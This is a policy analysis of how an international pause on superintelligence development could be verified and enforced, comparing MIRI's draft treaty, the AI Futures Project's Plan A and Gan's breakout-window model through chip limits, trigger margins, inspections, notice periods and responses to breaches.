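The model leaves out false alarms, since every finding in it is true and public. It also counts only the resources spent on monitoring, not the secrets inspectors might learn. Including either factor could make an agreement considerably less attractive, and the margin is small. In the main example, doubling the cost of monitoring rules out an agreement. Even when an agreement is supportable, racing remains an equilibrium, because each government will race if it expects the other to.

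In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) dispute that the race to superintelligence is a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that racing risks war, loss of control and the collapse of democratic checks at home, so a state that expects its rival to hold back would rather hold back too. They call this a *trust dilemma*. In an example with payoffs like theirs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice if a state thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same, so even very imperfect verification could be enough.

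The disagreement depends largely on how dangerous a lone breakout would be to the country attempting it. In his example, Gan assumes a 20% chance of catastrophe. If the chance were 34% or more, a successful breakout would be worth no more than a joint pause, and neither country would want to attempt one. A government that believed the risk was that high would not need to be deterred, but its rival could not easily know what it believed. The rival would have to monitor it as if it believed the risk was 20%, as long as it might.

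The finding that the window shrinks is more robust than the dates. Gan repeats the calculation with a path to superhuman research that takes 36 months instead of 18. Catch-up time still falls from 12 months to 5.8 after two years of compliance, and the last supportable date hardly moves, from month 18.9 to month 19.1. The result depends mainly on computing power continuing to grow while models do not improve.

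## Writing commitments that tolerate slow detection

In Gan's main example, a follower needs 12 months to catch up if it breaks out at the start of a pause, but less than 6 if it breaks out two years later, because both sides keep adding chips. If neither side could add chips, the follower would still need 12 months after two years. The terms of a commitment can therefore leave more time to respond even if detection stays slow. Some terms lengthen the breakout window, some bring evidence or a response sooner, and others limit the harm if the evidence comes late. All of them have drawbacks, and a few make another part of the problem worse.

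Two proposals for states contain most of these terms. Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed slowdown, AI advances under supervision and reaches superintelligence in 2040. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a November 2025 draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. The treaty would halt AI progress for as long as safety requires, possibly for decades.

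| Subject | Plan A | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Progress continues, with a pause at the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s | A ban above 10^24 operations; American and Chinese inspectors must approve runs above 10^22 |
| Research | Companies publish almost everything about how they train models | Governments ban or monitor work that makes general AI more capable or AI chips more efficient |
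| New chips | Both sides keep building, in places where the chips are easy to destroy | Production continues under monitoring, and the two governments may cap it |
| Oversight | Each country regulates its own companies | A joint technical body answers to a council of the United States and China |

### Limits on chips

Under MIRI's draft, every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach the banned 10^24 operations. At the same efficiency, a data centre with 100,000 of them would reach that total in about three hours. The limit therefore leaves years to detect a small hidden cluster, but almost no time to respond if a government expels the inspectors from its own data centres.

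MIRI's researchers recognise this problem and write that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and because they expect strong monitoring and a willingness to enforce the treaty to be enough. As a compromise, the draft allows a cap on annual chip production, so that no party can stockpile enough chips to advance quickly after leaving. The cap would address the growth that shrinks the window in Gan's model, but the world would lose the other benefits of the chips that weren't made.

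Splitting chips among many small sites would slow a large training run, but inspectors would have more places to watch. MIRI's draft instead concentrates chips where other parties can monitor and, if necessary, disable them. Concentration makes sense if the main fear is a secret project, but it is riskier if a government might openly seize its own data centres and start training the same day.

A milder limit would leave the chips in place and restrict their use. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that one step Kokotajlo wants now is a rule reserving 80% of computing power for customers and 20% for research. If research pace grows with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, a laboratory under this rule would do research at about 45% of the pace it could reach with all its chips, and would take more than twice as long to open a lead over a paused rival. But a violator could move the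 other 80% back to research very quickly, so the rule needs continuous monitoring.

### Limits on automated research

Hardware limits don't stop a laboratory from using AI to get more out of the chips it has. Amodei's second essay on pacing proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successor. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that he compares Anthropic's own 14-day wait to a control rod that keeps the automation loop from accelerating without human supervision.

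The length of the wait matters a great deal. Suppose a developer takes 60 days to build each generation of models and cannot start the next until it can use the newest model. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 23%, a 60-day wait doubles it, and a 90-day wait makes it two and a half times as long. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic's version exempts safety work, and that a qualified agency could extend the waiting period Amodei wants written into law. The exemption is sensible because people need the new model to study it, but it is also the obvious loophole, since a tool that finds flaws in a training run may help capability researchers as much as safety researchers. Embedded evaluators would have to distinguish safety work from capability work.

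A company that waits alone also risks falling behind. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay to its next pretraining run "very substantial", because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A law would remove this disadvantage within the United States but not abroad. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If China did not wait, a 90-day delay in each generation could in the worst case use up that lead in two to four generations.

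Others think the proposal is too weak. Common Dreams reports that AI safety experts expect the most dangerous advances to remain possible under it, and that Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei's essay has to assume well-run, moderately cautious companies can make the risks acceptable. Even so, the wait would give evaluators time to raise the alarm.

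MIRI's draft would ban or monitor research on better training methods, because such research would gradually make a limit on cluster size ineffective. The computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, 16 chips could do three years from now what 432 can do today. The draft would still allow AI for uses such as medicine and robotics. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. MIRI estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work.

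MIRI concedes in the draft that a few people with ordinary computers could escape this scrutiny. A larger problem, which has emerged since then, is that interviews and employment records reveal nothing about research done by AI agents. MIRI judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up progress toward superintelligence much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. METR has since attributed most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI. MIRI had warned that if models could automate much of AI development, a treaty would have to control their use as well as their training, which requires more invasive checks. A treaty signed now would probably need those checks from the start.

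### Trigger margins

A commitment can also take effect well before AI reaches the level that the parties fear. The trigger margin is the ordinary progress that a violator could make after crossing the trigger and before a response takes effect:

margin = speed-up factor × (detection lag + response time)

With quarterly inspections, the average lag in the earlier example is five months. If the response takes another month and the violator progresses at twice the ordinary pace, the margin is 2 × (5 + 1) = 12 months of ordinary progress. On an index that rises 15 points a year, the trigger should be 15 points below the dangerous level.

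| How the rival finds out | Lag plus response | Margin at a factor of 2 | Margin at a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators who warn it directly | 1.9 months | 3.8 months | 19 months |
| Quarterly inspections, average case | 6 months | 12 months | 5 years |
| Quarterly inspections, long enough for a 95% chance of detection | 16.5 months | 33 months | Almost 14 years |

The formula should use the factor the violator could reach during the breakout, which may be higher than today's. If the factor rose exponentially from two to four over those six months, the violator would make about 17 months of progress, instead of the 12 it would make at a constant factor of two. Sudden discoveries are harder to allow for. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal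 to almost two years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

The draft's own limit leaves a modest margin. It is a third of the computation used for DeepSeek-V3, a model near the frontier in August 2025, and algorithmic progress would close that gap in about a year. The head of the technical body could lower the limit immediately if delay posed a security risk. But the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto that approval.

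Wide margins make people give up useful AI long before it becomes dangerous, and at high speed-up factors the trigger may fall below the capabilities of models already in use. MIRI accepts that loss because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. Better detection can reduce it. In the example above, replacing quarterly inspections with embedded evaluators would let both sides advance by another eight months of ordinary progress before the trigger.

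Amodei's essay applies the idea to companies under one government. According to La Nación, he wants regulators to be able to block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds if their safeguards are inadequate. A regulator with that power could act without convincing the violator's competitors, but would still need a wide margin if it were slow.

### Continuous monitoring

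Declared data centres are the easiest place to shorten the lag, because inspectors know where they are and can stay there. Nuclear inspectors already do something similar. According to MIRI's draft, the IAEA collects data from more than 1,400 cameras and 400 other sensors, and American regulators keep two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. At a data centre, it is harder to check what the chips are computing than to confirm that they are still in their racks.

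| Technique | State of development | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors, cameras and seals | In use at nuclear sites | Cannot easily reveal what a running chip computes |
| Measurements of power, heat and network traffic | Possible now | Give clues rather than proof |
| Slow connections between chips, which hamper large training runs but let models serve customers | Possible with the training methods of 2025 | New methods may need less communication |
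| Secure monitoring built into chips | Two to five more years, by a 2025 estimate | Owners could probably bypass current versions |
| Checks that existing models are not doing forbidden research | Unclear how difficult this would be | May become less reliable as models improve |

MIRI thinks engineers could fit secure monitors to existing chips in one to two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were. Until then, its draft relies on people at the sites. If the technical body cannot tell whether chips are being used for forbidden work, the owner has to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. This protects the other side while the technology matures, but it could shut down services that millions of people use.

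The equipment seems affordable. Rodriguez and Cox report the AI Futures Project's estimate that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. Governments would probably worry more about spying than about cost. MIRI would let sensitive sites use more automated checks and admit fewer foreign inspectors, but those sites are where a rival would most expect a state to hide a project.

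### When a missing report counts as a breach

A party can delay detection by withholding its reports. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 5% chance of a breach, an honest party misses 2% of its reports by accident, and a violator withholds 60%. One missing report then raises the rival's estimate to 61%. If honest parties missed 10% of their reports, the estimate would rise to only 24%. A rule that treats silence as a breach therefore works only if honest parties rarely miss reports.

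Even with a 2% failure rate, an honest party that reports weekly has a 65% chance of missing at least one report in a year. Allowing a backup report within five days would cut the yearly chance of a false breach to about 2%, if the backup also failed 2% of the time for unrelated reasons. A party that stopped reporting altogether would be in breach within 12 days of its last report. It could file false reports instead, but they would have to match the camera footage and power meter readings.

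MIRI's draft has several rules of this kind. It treats unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, and it counts a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction. A party accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The host country must admit inspectors within 24 hours after the council calls for an inspection.

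But the council has to call for the inspection by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own site and the 24-hour deadline would never begin. The draft partly compensates by giving both governments all the technical body's data and letting them run their own investigations. A better rule would treat a veto as a missing report. That would encourage some frivolous demands for access, but the draft already limits inspections to 20 per country per year.

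### Open research

Plan A would also shorten the lag by making research public. Companies would publish how they train their models and what their research clusters are doing, but keep customers' conversations private. If a laboratory started forbidden research in a declared cluster, outside researchers could notice it before it produced a model. Kokotajlo also expects openness to improve safety research and make abuses of power easier to spot.

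The same openness would help covert projects. One of Plan A's developers estimates that under full research transparency, a covert project could use about 38% of all capability progress, while the wider world would get about 90% of the information that matters for safety decisions. If selected auditors see the research and release redacted reports, those estimates fall to 24% and about 40%. If the auditors work in near-total isolation, they fall to 7% and zero.

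The AI Futures Project accepts the larger leak because a hidden project would still be short of chips, though a new method could make even a small cluster dangerous. Companies would also lose trade secrets and have less reason to fund safety research that competitors can copy. Plan A would subsidize that research with public money.

### Agreed responses and readiness to restart

Each month of response time shortens the supportable pause in Gan's main example by about four months, so deciding in advance what follows a breach can be as useful as better monitoring. An agreement could, for instance, allow the other parties to restart at once if one party fails to explain an anomaly within five days or refuses inspectors. Because automatic responses could turn a misunderstanding into a race, they are better suited to reversible steps, such as restarting a training run under inspection, than to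 sabotage.

A quick restart also requires chips, staff and tested software on standby. A party would need the same things for a breakout of its own, so its rival might see the preparations as a threat. Inspectors could seal the reserved chips and report if anyone breaks the seals. Sealed chips would earn nothing during the pause, which is a serious cost for a company whose competitors are using theirs to serve customers.

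MIRI's draft mentions faster options that it doesn't require. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's clusters that let either side shut them off permanently, or chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep running. Either system could cut the response time from months to perhaps minutes, but it would also give a hostile government or a hacker the means to cripple another country's economy. Freedom Bunker quotes a related complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, that Amodei's essay discusses how to align AI but not how to align the officials who hold the kill switch.

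### Destroying new computing power

Tom Davidson of Forethought objects that computing power held back from research can be used to speed it up if the deal collapses. Under the 80/20 rule, a laboratory that returned all its chips to research would have five times as much research computing power and, on the square-root assumption, would move about 2.2 times as fast. The danger grows the longer the deal lasts. Kokotajlo, in the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, says a race after a breakdown could start with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. Research would then be about three to ten times as fast, and a three-month window would shrink to between nine days and four weeks.

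In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the new data centres are placed so that they would not outlast the deal. The United States builds its data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds its own in Canada, next to the United States. Neither country could defend its data centres for long, but each could destroy them before the other captured them. Both would then rely on smaller reserves of chips, in proportions that reflect the balance of power before the deal.

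Under the provision, a violator would gain less from a breach because it would lose most of the hardware it hoped to use, though it would keep any better algorithms it had developed. Canada and Mongolia would also have to accept data centres that their owners plan to blow up in a crisis. Because a mistake would be expensive, governments would want stronger evidence before acting. In the earlier example of monthly checks, waiting for a second alarm would add a month to the detection lag.

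Even so, the project has good reason to plan for collapse. One of Plan A's developers estimates about a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years, and about a 20% chance that a covert project would overtake it. By those estimates, a treaty that detects cheating very well but has no provisions for an open breakdown would fail to address the more likely failure.

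### Scheduled restarts and tightening standards

A short pause depends less on detection. If both sides in Gan's main example were due to restart just before month 12, a secret breakout could not succeed before the pause ended, even if nobody noticed it. The parties could renew the pause, but only after each had proved that it had kept the first one. Since computing power would have grown by then, the second pause would have to be shorter than 8.6 months.

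Kokotajlo doubts that such a short pause would achieve enough. He thinks solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue intended goals, would take far more than a few months, and even a decade might not be enough for human researchers working alone. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* warns that if a pause has a fixed end date, companies might spend the last part of it preparing to race, and lobbyists could focus their efforts on that date. Requiring proof of compliance before each renewal would not remove these incentives, but it would stop one undetected breakout from lasting through several terms.

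For longer pauses, the detection standard should become stricter as computing power grows. With a one-month response, the longest tolerable lag in Gan's example falls from 11 months at the start to 7.6 after a year and 4.7 after two. Quarterly inspections with an average lag of five months would meet the standard until about month 23. The parties should write these tightening limits into the original agreement, because a government that plans to cheat will not agree to stricter inspections later. They could tie the limits to the number of chips in use instead of the date, in case computing power grows faster than expected.

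Gan also finds that matched safety research, in which both countries do their share during the pause, moves the last supportable month from 18.9 to 25.5. The formulas given earlier produce a shift of about this size if a joint pause is worth 2.6 to each country instead of 2.5. A more valuable pause gives each side less reason to break out and more reason to pay for monitoring. The parties would have to verify that the research was really about safety, as they would under Anthropic's exemption. The commitment has to be mutual because otherwise a country might let the other pay for research that benefits both.

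### Notice periods and exit

A notice period gives the remaining parties time to prepare for a withdrawal, but it also delays any party that wants to leave because a rival has cheated. If a paused party must give four months' notice while its rival advances at twice the ordinary pace, the rival gains eight months of ordinary progress before the party may restart. With 12 months' notice, the rival gains two years of ordinary progress.

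*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a July 2026 paper on exit terms, recommends four months' notice for withdrawal. That is shorter than most notice periods, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months, the Paris Agreement requires a year, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years. Lennart Finke, who wrote the paper, chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement started building one, the members could leave in time to stay ahead of it. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

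The paper also recommends a five-year term, with a possible two-year extension if the parties cannot agree on conditions for relaxing the limits. Unless the agreement also capped hardware, five years would be more than three years too long for deterrence to work in Gan's main example.

MIRI's draft requires a state to give 12 months' notice before leaving, and to surrender or disable all its large clusters and chip-making equipment first. This makes leaving unattractive to a state that wants to race. But it also prevents a state whose rival has cheated from lawfully leaving and restarting its own programme, so that state's only effective response would be to stop the violator. On credible evidence of a violation, any party may escalate from sanctions to cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. In an emergency, it may skip the milder steps.

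If a government thinks a race would be fatal, as in Gan's high-risk case, its threat to disable the violator's data centres may be more believable than a threat to restart, because disabling a data centre would not start an AI race. Between nuclear powers, however, it could lead to war.
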